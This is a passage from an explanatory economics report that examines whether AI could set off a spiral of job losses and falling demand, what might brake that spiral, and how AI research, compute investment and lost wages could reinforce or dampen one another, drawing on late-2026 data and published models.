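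Fornaro and Wolf's example separates a slump from a fall in labour's share. AI lowers labour's share from 60 to 57 percent and eventually allows the economy to produce ten percent more. What happens next depends on whether the central bank keeps total spending high enough for full employment or leaves its interest rate, adjusted for inflation, where it was. Starting from an output of 100, the long-run results are:

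| | Output | Labour's share | Total wages | Owners' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 60% | 60 | 40 |
| After AI, with full employment | 110 | 57% | 63 | 47 |
| After AI, with no policy response | 93 | 57% | 53 | 40 |

Labour's share is the same in both of the later cases, but workers earn more than before without the slump and much less with it. Owners also do better without the slump. Fornaro and Wolf chose these figures to illustrate the mechanism and do not predict that AI will cause a slump. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) assumes that output stays at its full potential throughout, so its results can't show whether job losses would cause a recession.

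*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) shows that AI can raise wages while reducing labour's share of income. In its model, the share falls only if AI and labour are substitutes in the tasks they both do. But if the share dropped from 56 to 46 percent, as in the memo, output would have to grow 22 percent to keep total wages level.

Unemployment can be high without a slump. In *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Unemployment*, a Federal Reserve working paper, AI eventually triples productivity while employment falls by 23 percent. If productivity means output per worker, total output would be about 2.3 times as high as before.

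In *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy*, Brault, Haghighi and Yang (2026) study an economy where AI reduces demand for labour in one part more than in the other. Unemployment appears because employers can't easily cut wages. A central bank can encourage more spending overall but can't direct it to the workers who need it.

The unemployment rate can also leave out much of the damage. The product manager who now drives for Uber has lost three quarters of her income but still counts as employed. Chen points out that companies may stop hiring before they lay anyone off, and jobs that nobody creates are hard to count.

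Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for signs of the spiral in industries where mass layoffs and falling profits occur together, since technology that cuts costs normally raises profits. They expect the effect of lost demand to be strongest where many small companies compete, and name customer support as one place to start. In March 2026, they judged that job losses had not yet been large or fast enough for the effect to show.

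## What would stop a spiral of job losses, and is it working?

At least seven mechanisms can weaken a link in the displacement spiral. The table lists them in the order of the loop, from a company's decision to automate to the government's response.

| Brake | Link it weakens | How soon it acts | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption and the cost of running AI | From better AI to layoffs | From the start | AI becomes cheap and easy to install |
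| Lower prices | From layoffs to lower spending | Months to years | Companies keep the savings |
| Spending and investment out of profits | From layoffs to lower spending | Months to years | A few rich owners save the gains |
| Lower wages and new kinds of work | From layoffs to lost income | Years | Retraining takes longer than displacement |
| Unemployment insurance and lower tax bills | From lost income to lower spending | Weeks | Benefits run out, or people never qualified |
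| Interest-rate cuts | From lower spending to weak sales | A year or more for the full effect | Rates are near zero, or inflation is high |
| New public transfers | From lost income to lower spending | Weeks after a law passes | Legislators disagree or stop too soon |

Two days after CitriniResearch published its memo, the trading firm Citadel Securities replied with *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a note by its strategist Frank Flight. The note argues that AI could cause a lasting fall in demand only if five things happened together: adoption sped up a great deal, AI replaced nearly all labour, governments did nothing, new investment absorbed almost none of the profits, and compute grew without constraint.

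### Slow adoption and the cost of running AI

New technologies usually spread along an S-shaped curve. Flight expected the share of people using AI every day at work to be rising sharply if mass displacement were close, but that share was stable in survey data from the St. Louis Fed.

Company surveys from the same months also found light use of AI. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. More than two thirds used AI regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed 734 executives and called adoption "widespread but shallow", with most firms doing little more than paying for subscriptions.

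This evidence has become outdated quickly. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about 12 times what it had been a year earlier, so some customers were using far more AI. Surveys that ask people how often they use AI also miss agents that run on their own, such as one that processes invoices overnight. Slow adoption mainly makes each round of the loop take longer, which still helps because several of the other brakes need years to work.

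Flight's second argument is that the rising price of compute would limit automation. Replacing office workers on a large scale would take far more compute than companies use now, and the extra demand would push up its price. Once AI costs more than a person for some task, companies would stop automating that task. The logic is sound, but AI is often far cheaper than a person. In Todd's coding example, the cost of AI would have to rise a hundredfold, and so far the cost of a given capability has been falling quickly. Cost could more plausibly limit the automation of long tasks that need the most expensive models and a lot of human checking.

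### Lower prices

When automation cuts costs, competition pushes companies to pass some of the saving on to customers, who then have money left for other things. Flight cites the economist John Maynard Keynes's 1930 prediction of a fifteen-hour working week by the early twenty-first century. Productivity rose about as much as Keynes expected, but people mostly chose to consume more rather than work less.

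Lower prices do much more for people who still have their jobs than for those who have lost them. The product manager in the CitriniResearch memo, whose pay drops from $180,000 to $45,000, could keep buying the same things only if prices fell by three quarters. Her mortgage payment wouldn't fall at all. Lower prices therefore slow the spiral best when a small group loses income and a large group saves money.

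Executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues expected that over the next three years AI would raise productivity at their firms by 1.4 percent, raise output by 0.8 percent, and cut employment by 0.7 percent. On those forecasts, a little over half of the productivity gain would become extra output. If sales didn't grow, the same productivity gain would require employment to fall by about twice as much. But each executive was forecasting for one firm, and some of the extra sales would be taken from competitors, so output across the economy might grow less than these answers imply.

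So far, cheaper AI has not lowered prices overall. US inflation was 3.8 percent in October 2026 on the Federal Reserve's preferred measure of consumer prices. Hourly wages rose 3 percent in the year to November, as Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. AI may have made some services cheaper, but the average worker's pay bought less than a year before.

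### Spending and investment out of profits

Flight accepts that owners spend less of an extra dollar than workers do, but points out that owners can still reinvest or spend their profits, and that governments can tax them. The note puts AI investment at $650 billion, or 2 percent of US GDP.

That would not be enough to offset the lost spending in the memo's scenario, where labour's share of GDP falls by ten points. At the invented spending rates from the earlier example, 90 percent of wages and 50 percent of profits, spending would fall by 4 percent of GDP, or $1.3 trillion a year. AI investment would have to triple to make up for that, and more than triple if companies imported many of the chips.

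At today's much smaller rate of displacement, investment is clearly helping. In November 2026, American manufacturers added 13,000 jobs, which Rainey attributes partly to AI investment, and construction firms added 8,000. These jobs depend on companies continuing to build, because running a data centre takes far fewer people than building one.

### Lower wages and new kinds of work

If displaced workers accept lower pay, employers have more reason to hire them, but the lost income can also reduce spending. Suppose AI can do a $100 job for $30. A worker who tries to keep that job by matching that price takes a 70 percent pay cut, and her spending falls nearly as much as if she had been laid off. Lower wages help more when they lead employers to hire people for work that AI can't do.

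There is little sign of this adjustment in pay so far. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that the occupations most exposed to AI had adjusted through employment rather than base pay. That fits the rigid wages in Brault and colleagues' model.

New kinds of work usually take the longest to appear. Flight mentions a surge in applications to start businesses, which is encouraging, but many new businesses never hire anyone. The kind of experience people have also matters. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment fell among young workers in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, which textbooks and written procedures can teach. It grew among experienced workers in occupations that rely on tacit knowledge, which people learn through practice. A retraining course can teach codified knowledge in months, but tacit knowledge takes years on the job,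 which is a serious problem if companies have stopped hiring beginners.

### Unemployment insurance and lower tax bills

Unemployment benefits and income taxes can slow a spiral of job losses without anyone making a new decision, so economists call them *automatic stabilisers*. Someone who loses a job can start receiving benefits within weeks, and owes less tax as soon as her income drops.

American unemployment benefits replace little of a well-paid worker's salary, because states cap the weekly payment and usually stop paying after 26 weeks. If a state pays at most $500 a week, the product manager would receive $13,000 over half a year, in place of $90,000 in salary. Benefits would therefore offset less of the lost income in a spiral among white-collar workers than in an ordinary recession, when many of the people laid off earn less.

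Her lower tax bill helps her more. Suppose she paid 25 percent of her income in tax at $180,000 and pays 10 percent at $45,000. Her tax bill falls from $45,000 to $4,500, which offsets 30 percent of her lost pay for as long as her income stays low. But most American states have to balance their budgets, so when their tax revenue falls they cut spending or raise taxes, which undoes part of the benefit.

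Unemployment insurance also misses the people AI seems to have affected most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employers mostly hired fewer young workers rather than dismissing more of them. A graduate who never gets a first job usually can't claim benefits, because eligibility depends on past earnings.

### Interest-rate cuts

When spending falls, a central bank can cut interest rates, which makes it cheaper to borrow for houses, cars and machinery. Markets often respond immediately, but households and companies can take a year or more to change their plans.

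At the end of 2026, US interest rates were going up. *The Fed is poised to raise rates again* (Revell, 2026) reported that markets expected the Federal Reserve to raise its rate by a quarter of a point in December, to between 4 and 4.25 percent. Employers had cut jobs in November, but forecasters still expected a rate increase, according to Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026). EconoTimes' *Fed Debate Widens as Warsh Rejects Routine Forward Guidance* (2026) reported broad support for further increases among Fed officials in October.

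This is strong evidence against a spiral already being under way, since a central bank has no reason to restrain spending that is collapsing. But it also suggests how this brake could fail. A week before replying to the memo, Flight (2026) argued in *Infl-AI-tion Risks* that AI investment, lower immigration and tariffs were likely to push inflation up. If office workers lost their jobs while construction, electricity and imported goods were still getting more expensive, the Fed would have to choose between supporting employment and controlling prices.

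Before the December decision, the Fed could cut by a little under four points before its rate reached zero. Between September 2007 and December 2008 it cut by about five, and unemployment still reached 10 percent the following autumn, close to the 10.2 percent in the memo. (Central banks can also buy bonds once rates are at zero, though economists disagree about how much that helps.)

Inflation affects how much an interest rate cut can achieve. When prices rise 3.8 percent a year, people who borrow at zero interest gain 3.8 percent in real terms, which gives them a strong reason to borrow. If AI made prices fall 2 percent a year, the same loan would cost them 2 percent in real terms. Falling prices would help consumers but leave the central bank with less power to revive spending.

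### New public transfers

A government can also send people money directly and quickly. The US Congress passed its main pandemic relief law in late March 2020, and payments began in mid-April. But almost everyone could see that the pandemic had closed businesses, and legislators expected it to end. AI-related job losses would probably build up over years, and people would argue about whether AI had caused them.

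The cost depends on where the money comes from. In the ten-point example above, spending has fallen by $1.3 trillion a year. If workers spend 90 percent of what they receive, the government could restore total spending by borrowing about $1.4 trillion a year and giving it to them. Taxing profits instead would also reduce the owners' spending, so the government would have to transfer about $3.25 trillion a year, equal to all the wages lost. Borrowing on that scale year after year would be hard to sustain, and the tax would be a huge political change. Income and payroll taxes supply most federal revenue, so a fall in wages would also shrink the government's income just as it needed more.

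Flight predicts that democracies will respond to mass job displacement with new fiscal policy and regulation. They probably would eventually, but the severity of the spiral depends on whether they act before defaults spread to lenders.

### How well does Citadel's reply hold up?

The reply convincingly rebuts the claim that the spiral has no natural brake. There are several, and Flight is right that the memo says little about some of them. But the five conditions are too strict, because a severe slump doesn't require AI to replace nearly all labour. In Fornaro and Wolf's example, a fall of only three points in labour's share lowers output by 7 percent if the central bank doesn't respond. Several brakes each working a little too slowly could be as harmful as one failing completely.

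Flight also objects to "Ghost GDP" on accounting grounds, arguing that output can't keep booming while demand collapses. But the accounts would also balance in an economy that produces 7 percent less than before, so this objection doesn't rule out a slump.

In the early nineteenth century, British output per worker grew for decades while wages hardly rose after inflation, a period that economic historians call *Engels' pause*. Flight argues that new wants eventually create new work, but that would have been little comfort to someone who spent a whole career in that period. Britain's economy kept growing throughout, however, which supports Flight on the narrower question of whether demand would collapse.

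Some of Flight's job-market evidence is also less reassuring than it looks. Advertisements for software engineers had risen 11 percent in a year, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that generative AI can lead employers to advertise more jobs with less intention of filling them. Payrolls are therefore a better guide than advertisements.

### Employment by age and exposure to AI

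The best payroll evidence comes from ADP, a company that processes wages for American employers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed a fixed group of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could affect and divided them into five groups.

Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026. In the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, it grew by about 4 percent. The researchers found no sign of widespread job losses from AI.

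Employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and rose about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81), up from a gap of 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap.

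Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allow for remote work and each occupation's sensitivity to higher interest rates. It appears mainly where people use AI to do tasks for them, rather than to help them do the tasks themselves. However, it shrinks when they adjust for education, and some of the divergence began before ChatGPT. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a summary of the findings, adds that the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys, mostly because of differences in education, health care and public administration.

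*The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank and the OECD attribute most of the weakness in youth employment to a cooling economy and a long-standing mismatch between young people's skills and the available jobs, rather than to AI. Given where the gap appears, AI has probably reduced hiring in some entry-level occupations, but nobody knows by how much.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

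Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026, 71 percent more than in October (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They attributed 20,992 of these to AI, over 16 times the October figure (中财网, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临*, 2026). In the first 11 months of the year, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, which was 21 percent of all announced cuts and 160 percent more than a year earlier.

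Total announced job cuts fell 41 percent from the same months of 2025, to 692,510, and hiring plans rose. Much of the drop came from government, where cuts fell 92 percent after an exceptional year. Excluding government, cuts fell by nearly a quarter. Companies blamed AI for more layoffs but announced fewer overall, whereas a spiral would have increased the total.

The layoffs are spreading to other industries, though. Insurers announced 5,711 cuts in November, their highest monthly total on record. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) quotes Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, as saying that consumer-goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were now citing AI as a reason for cuts. Procter & Gamble plans to cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030.

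These numbers measure announcements and the reasons companies choose to give. A company with weak sales may prefer to cite AI, because investors like efficiency more than falling demand. Other companies may use AI to avoid hiring without announcing anything. Even if the count is accurate, 142,393 jobs are less than a tenth of one percent of American employment.

### Productivity, wages and spending

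Executives disagree about whether AI has made their firms more productive. Most of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed had seen no effect so far. *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, a survey of nearly 750 executives, found labour productivity gains, especially in finance and highly skilled services. Respondents expected these gains to strengthen in 2026.

The second survey's updated version, by Baslandze and colleagues, may help reconcile the two surveys. It finds a "productivity paradox", probably because revenue gains come later. A company whose staff finish reports faster may not sell anything more for a year or two. The surveys also cover different countries and firms. Executives in both expected small net job losses. Baslandze and colleagues found that larger companies planned to cut routine clerical jobs, while smaller ones planned to add technical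 jobs. Employees in the four-country survey were more hopeful than their bosses, expecting AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 percent.

In an economy with 160 million jobs, a cut of 0.7 percent over three years would eliminate about 1.1 million, or 31,000 a month. That would be noticeable when hiring is already weak, but it is far from the memo's scenario.

Labour's share of income may be falling for reasons that have little to do with AI. Consider a year in which American employment stayed level, output grew 2 percent, average wages rose 3 percent and prices rose 3.7 percent. Total wages would rise 3 percent and the dollar value of output 5.8 percent, so labour's share would drop from 56 to about 54.5 percent. Pay often falls behind when inflation is high, so one such year would not be evidence of displacement. Several consecutive years of decline with inflation back to normal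 would be harder to explain without automation.

Total spending does not appear to be falling. The economy was still growing in late 2026 and producing more with less labour, according to Andrew Husby, a BNP Paribas economist whom Rainey quotes. Some sectors that depend on consumers did lose jobs in November, with leisure and hospitality down 31,000 and retail down 6,000. One month proves little, but households worried about their income usually cut back on restaurants and hotels early.

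### Why low unemployment doesn't test the brakes

US unemployment fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent in November even though employers cut 6,000 jobs, because 178,000 people left the workforce. The workforce had shrunk by a million over the year. If those million people had all still been looking for work, unemployment would have been about 4.6 percent. Some had retired, and lower immigration also reduces the workforce, so this is an upper estimate of the unemployment that the official rate might leave out.

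Economists disagreed about the report. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong", since an economy near full employment has few people left to hire. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and described an economy in which companies neither hire nor fire much. In such an economy, people with jobs are fairly safe but people looking for their first job struggle to get hired, which is also the pattern in the ADP data.

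The evidence suggests that unemployment is low because AI has displaced few people, rather than because damping mechanisms have helped many displaced workers find other jobs. Low unemployment is therefore weak evidence that those mechanisms work. American employers hire millions of people every month, so the economy can absorb 142,393 announced layoffs over 11 months without special help. The Fed hasn't had to cut rates in response to AI, and Congress hasn't had to replace lost wages on a large scale, so we know very little about how well either measure would work.

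The closest thing to a test comes from young workers, some of whom may have been displaced. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at the ADP firms fell by about 2 percent between November 2022 and June 2026. Together with the employment changes in the more and less exposed occupations, this implies that about 57 percent of the young workers employed in November 2022 were in the more exposed group. For every 100 young workers employed then, the more exposed occupations lost about 6.3 jobs and the others gained about 4.3, offsetting roughly two thirds of the loss.

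That estimate probably overstates the brake's strength. Every older age group grew over the same period, by as much as 11 percent, so many of the 4.3 jobs would presumably have been added without AI. The firms in the sample are also larger than average, and all of them survived the whole period. The calculation does suggest that moving to other work can offset much of a small shock, but it doesn't show what would happen if experienced workers needed those jobs too.

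### Readings that would show the brakes failing

No single statistic would show that the brakes had failed, because an ordinary recession also raises unemployment and reduces spending. Several have to move together:

| Productivity and profits | Total wages after inflation | Total spending after inflation | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Rising | New work and lower prices are offsetting job losses |
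| Rising | Falling | Rising | Workers lose ground, but profits or transfers support demand |
| Falling | Falling | Falling | An ordinary recession |
| Rising | Falling | Falling despite rate cuts | The brakes are failing |

Total output can't keep rising while total spending falls, so the warning sign is rising output per worker and rising profits in the industries that use AI most, combined with falling spending across the whole economy. The evidence would be much stronger if spending kept falling for a year after the first rate cuts, because the cuts should have had an effect by then. If the Fed's rate had reached zero and prices were falling too, only government spending, including public transfers, could restore demand quickly.

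Profits could later fall too, once lost sales outweighed the savings on wages, and the economy would then look like it was in an ordinary recession. To distinguish a spiral from a recession, researchers could compare similar companies whose sales fell by different amounts. If the companies that lost the most sales also automated the most jobs, weak demand would be causing further displacement. If they had instead postponed their AI projects to save money, weak demand would not be driving more automation, and the spiral would have stopped there, even with unemployment high.

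The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates its payroll figures by age and AI exposure every month, so a change in the early pattern should be visible fairly soon. The most worrying change would be if a gap like the 19 percent one among young workers appeared among people in their forties, who have mortgages and spend much more.

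## Can the loops remove or strengthen each other's brakes?

A shortage of chips for experiments slows AI research, but a laboratory whose models sell well can buy more chips. The compute loop then weakens a brake on the research loop. Anyone who assumes a fixed stock of chips when studying AI research will miss this effect.

Two loops that would each fade alone can grow when they feed each other. Suppose each loop has a gain of 0.7, and each unit of change in one also adds 0.4 units to the other in the next round. The table starts with a change of 100 in the first loop.

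| Round | First loop, alone | First loop, linked | Second loop, linked | Linked total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 | 70 | 70 | 40 | 110 |
| 2 | 49 | 65 | 56 | 121 |
| 3 | 34 | 68 | 65 | 133 |
| 4 | 24 | 74 | 73 | 146 |

The pair has a gain of 1.1, so the total grows 10 percent a round. Someone watching only the first loop would see it shrink from 100 to 65 in two rounds and could reasonably conclude that it was dying out.

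Linking two loops raises their combined gain only if each loop feeds the other. When both loops have the same gain, the combined gain is that gain plus the square root of the product of the two links, here 0.7 + √(0.4 × 0.4) = 1.1. If the second loop had no effect on the first, the combined gain would stay at 0.7, however strongly the first loop drove the second.

The same arithmetic applies to laboratories that learn from each other. Burtsev extended the model of AI research to several organisations and found that shared improvements could make the whole field self-amplifying even when no single organisation was. Measuring the research loop at one company can therefore understate its strength across the field.

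### A network of research sectors

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to the whole economy. It models several research sectors, such as AI algorithms and computing hardware, where progress in one can make research in the others more productive. The loops reinforce each other through two channels. In the technological channel, better software provides AI researchers that can also design chips, and better chips run more AI researchers. In the economic channel, AI raises output, and some of the extra output pays for more research and computing power.

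Growth is explosive, meaning its rate keeps rising, if the two channels together outweigh diminishing returns. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a summary for general readers, Davidson and colleagues write that this requires each dollar spent on running AI to eventually return more than a dollar of output.

Whether the economy meets the condition depends on labour's share of income, how steeply returns diminish in each field, and how many tasks AI has taken over. With historical estimates for the first two, the economy meets it once AI has taken over only 13 percent of the tasks in every sector. Automating a task in hardware research counts several times as much toward the condition as automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because returns have diminished much less in hardware.

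Growth responds slowly to automation at first. Automating 8 percent of tasks doubles the long-run growth rate. An economy whose growth rose from 2 to 4 percent this way would seem to be in an ordinary boom, although it would be more than halfway to the threshold.

In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks elsewhere, and output becomes infinite (a *singularity*) within six years. No real economy could produce infinite output, but growth would become extraordinarily fast well before then.

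### What the six-year result assumes

The result depends heavily on how tasks combine. Davidson and colleagues use a Cobb-Douglas function, which has an elasticity of substitution of one, so more of one task can always make up for less of another. If AI takes over tasks that account for 13 percent of costs and then does 100 times as much of them, output rises 1.8-fold (100^0.13). If it does a million times as much, output rises sixfold, and there is no ceiling. With an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of AI labour could raise output by more than 15 percent.

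Davidson and colleagues call this second pattern *endogenous dampening*: as AI workers multiply, each additional one adds less, and growth gradually slows. They consider such bottlenecks important, but the six-year simulation leaves them out. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects them to delay the large gains. Computers invert matrices very quickly, for example, but people still decide which matrix to invert. Jones argues that growth can't accelerate until AI has taken over the vast majority of these weak links.

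Bottlenecks don't rule out explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. With an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling on output is one divided by the share of tasks that people still do, weighted by cost. Output can at most double when people do half the tasks and quadruple when they do a quarter. Each further doubling requires AI to take over half of the remaining human work, so output can keep accelerating only if each halving takes less time than the one before. The disagreement with Jones is largely about whether this is likely. The last human tasks may be the hardest to automate, but AI will also be much better by the time it reaches them.

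The simulation also starts with AI already doing all software research, which is itself a very large step. Davidson and colleagues add that physical limits on building computers could slow the process, and that an economy only just past the threshold might take many decades to explode. These caveats make the six-year date less useful than their condition, which shows what researchers need to measure.

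Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, also found that growth surged more easily than expected in GATE, a separate model that links AI investment, automation and growth. They also cite a contrasting forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will add less than 2 percent to US GDP over ten years.

### Adding the economic loops to the research loop

Cunningham and colleagues apply the condition to AI development. Progress accelerates if three terms add up to more than one:

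research loop + training compute and data bought with AI's earnings + research compute bought with AI's earnings > 1

By their rough figures, the first term is 0.56, so the other two would have to add 0.44 for the total to reach one. Between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI's revenue grew by roughly 0.5 percent for each one percent increase in effective compute. At face value, the loop through training compute would then add 0.5 and bring the total to 1.06, although each loop alone is well below one.

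But the 0.5 is not a measured causal effect. The true figure could be much lower, which would bring the total below one. The formula also assumes that one percent more revenue buys one percent more compute, which requires chips to be available at a steady price. Cunningham and colleagues have not yet estimated the full condition, which needs five more elasticities than the research loop alone. They expect the economic loops to be slower.

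### Software, chip design and chip production

Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) gives probabilities for three loops, assuming that AI has automated the work in each loop and leaving out regulation and other human obstacles.

| Loop | Estimated return to research, r | Chance that it sustains acceleration alone | Chance together with the loops above it |
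|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 1.2, possibly 0.4 to 3.6 | 50% | |
| Chip technology (research and design) | About 4, before allowing for physical limits | 65% | 75% |
| Chip production | Above 1, with no exact figure | 80% | 90% |

Forethought starts its estimate for chip technology from a historical return of about 5 for all inputs to hardware research. It lowers this to 3 because human thought is perhaps 60 percent of those inputs, then raises it to 6.8 because better chips also let developers train more capable AI. It then lowers the estimate to 4 because the easier improvements will be gone. Forethought reduces its confidence further because many experts believe current chip designs are approaching fundamental limits.

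The figure for chip production assumes that robots can build chip factories and more robots, so doubling the number of robots doubles what they can build. Any improvement in the robots then raises the return above one. Scarce minerals could bring it back down, though Forethought notes that innovation has historically more than made up for scarcity.

The slower, physical loops may have weaker diminishing returns because builders can copy a factory that already works, whereas software researchers have to find a new idea for every improvement. In a review of economic models, Trammell and Korinek similarly conclude that fully automating production would greatly raise growth under a wide range of assumptions, while automating research alone might not. However, both arguments depend on machines that can do all the physical work, and no robots today can build a chip factory unaided.

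Forethought adds the returns to software and chip research together because both loops enlarge the same AI workforce. If one percent more cumulative research effort makes software 0.7 percent more efficient and chips 0.6 percent better, the same number of chips can run about 1.3 percent more AI researchers. Progress then accelerates even though neither return alone is above one.

The combined probabilities are lower than they would be if the loops were independent. With independent loops, the chance that at least one of the first two was strong enough by itself would be 82.5 percent (1 − 0.5 × 0.35), compared with Forethought's 75 percent for both together. Forethought expects the loops to succeed or fail together to some extent. For example, all three would be weaker if greater intelligence did little to help research. Forethought calls the piece a rough research note, and its percentages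 are best read as informed guesses.

Because the loops run at different speeds, growth could seem to stall and later resume. If the first loop in the earlier example completed a round every month but help from the second took four years to arrive, the first loop's additions would fall to one percent of their original size in 13 months. Growth would pick up again once the help arrived, because a delay in a link doesn't change whether the pair eventually grows. A burst of software progress could likewise fade and then resume when new chip factories opened.

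### Lost wages and the market for AI

Links between loops can also slow them down. Suppose AI progress has a gain of 1.1 and would run away by itself, while the displacement spiral of lost consumer spending has a gain of 0.6. If each unit of AI progress removes 0.3 units of spending, and each unit of lost spending removes 0.3 units of AI progress, an initial advance of 100 leads to further advances of 110, 112, 108, 99, 88 and 75, so the displacement spiral stops the AI loop from running away.

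The strength of this link depends on who pays for AI. The lost sales that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe would leave AI suppliers with poorer customers. *The Reverse Big Push* (2026) shows why those customers might still buy more AI at first. In its model, a human team is a fixed cost, while companies pay only for the AI they use.

For example, a support team might cost $100,000 a month however many orders the company receives, while AI costs $1 per order. At 120,000 orders a month, the team is cheaper. If layoffs elsewhere reduce orders to 80,000, AI is cheaper, so the company dismisses the team and its AI supplier gains $80,000 a month. If every company had kept its team, orders might have stayed at 120,000 and no company would have had reason to switch. After the switch, any further fall in orders reduces the AI bill. Lost wages can therefore raise AI revenue while companies are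 still replacing staff and lower it afterwards.

Interest rates add a link in the other direction. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, heavy investment in automation first raises the interest rate consistent with full employment. Later, weak spending by workers lowers that rate, possibly below zero. Job displacement would then make it cheaper to borrow for data centres, although lenders might hesitate if the borrowers' customers were getting poorer.

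The compute loop slows the displacement spiral as long as construction continues. According to the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, the AI boom has supported demand, trade and share prices despite trade tensions and higher energy costs. A sudden end to the boom would remove that support.

### Share prices and research budgets

Cunningham and colleagues note that most laboratories' budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue. This strengthens the research loop when investors are optimistic, because a better model attracts money before it has earned any. The same dependence can lead to research cuts when share prices fall.

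The effect would vary greatly between companies. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI's costs exceeded its revenue by $13.5 billion. If outside funding for that gap fell by a third and the company had no reserves, it would have to cut spending by $4.5 billion, or 19 percent. At Anthropic, whose revenue nearly covered its costs, the same fall in funding would require a cut of about one percent. The falls in share prices in late 2026 have not yet led to any known cut in a leading laboratory's research budget, so this brake is still only a possibility.

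### Faster progress makes models and chips lose value

When AI research speeds up, each model has less time to earn back its cost. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, tracked weekly sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can easily switch between models. A leading model's share of revenue halved within twelve weeks of its launch period and fell by 96 percent in a year. Competitors' newer models took four fifths of the lost share, and price cuts had almost no effect.

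Zhang and colleagues found that the rate of loss equals buyers' sensitivity to capability multiplied by the growth in competitors' capability. If competitors improved twice as fast, the twelve-week half-life would shrink to six. In a market of constant size, a model's lifetime revenue would fall from about 17 times its first week's revenue to about 9 times. Developers would have to halve the cost of each model to keep the same margin. They might manage this if AI did more of the development.

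Market growth has hidden most of this loss. Revenue on OpenRouter grew about twelvefold over a typical leading model's first year, so models still on sale a year later earned only 8 percent less than before. If the market stopped growing, revenue would fall in proportion to share. Share probably falls more slowly among large companies than on OpenRouter, because they take longer to switch models. On OpenRouter, a model's share has a half-life of nine weeks in programming and about seven months in role-play, and does not decline in translation.

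Better software could raise or lower what chips earn, depending on how strongly demand responds to price. *The Price of Progress* attributes a yearly fall of about threefold in the price of a given level of AI performance to better algorithms. If the same chips can do three times as much work and the price elasticity of demand is 1.5, they earn 44 percent more in total. With an elasticity of 0.5, they earn two thirds less. Chip rents rose in early 2026 while software was improving quickly, so demand was evidently strong enough at that time to keep better software from lowering them.

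Newer chips are a clearer threat to the value of old ones. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) tracked second-hand prices for two Nvidia chips up to March 2026. The V100, released in 2018, had lost 99.4 percent of its value and cost $60. The A100, released in 2020, had lost 84.2 percent and cost $1,900. The V100 lost an average of about 48 percent a year and the A100 about 27 percent, and both lost value faster as they aged. If AI speeds up chip design, it could shorten the useful life of data centres that companies are still paying for and make lenders less willing to accept chips as collateral.

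*Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) points out, though, that owners can still move old chips to less demanding work. *DumpsterCluster*'s builders, for example, used careful software engineering to run a large language model on the $60 chips.

### Measuring the links

Revenue, research and chip orders would rise together if investors became more optimistic, so a simultaneous rise is weak evidence that the loops are driving each other. To test for that, researchers need events that affect one loop before the others. Cunningham and colleagues want data on how laboratories' financing costs respond to changes in capability. If interest rates on a laboratory's debt fell sharply after it produced an unexpectedly good model, and its research budget grew soon afterwards, the link from research to finance and back would be strong.

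The link from software to chips should be visible in the rate of hardware progress. If the yearly gain in chips' cost-effectiveness rose well above the usual 30 percent without chip companies employing more engineers, AI would probably be strengthening the hardware loop. A shorter time from the start of a chip's design to its first production would be an earlier sign.

AI suppliers could check whether lost wages affect what their customers spend on AI. If the customers that lost the most sales also cut their AI spending the most, the displacement spiral would be slowing the compute loop. If those customers spent more on AI, that would support the mechanism in *The Reverse Big Push*. Second-hand chip prices in the weeks after a major software improvement would show whether better software makes existing hardware less valuable, provided no new chip reached the market in that time.

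## Do governments, voters and companies slow the loops in time?

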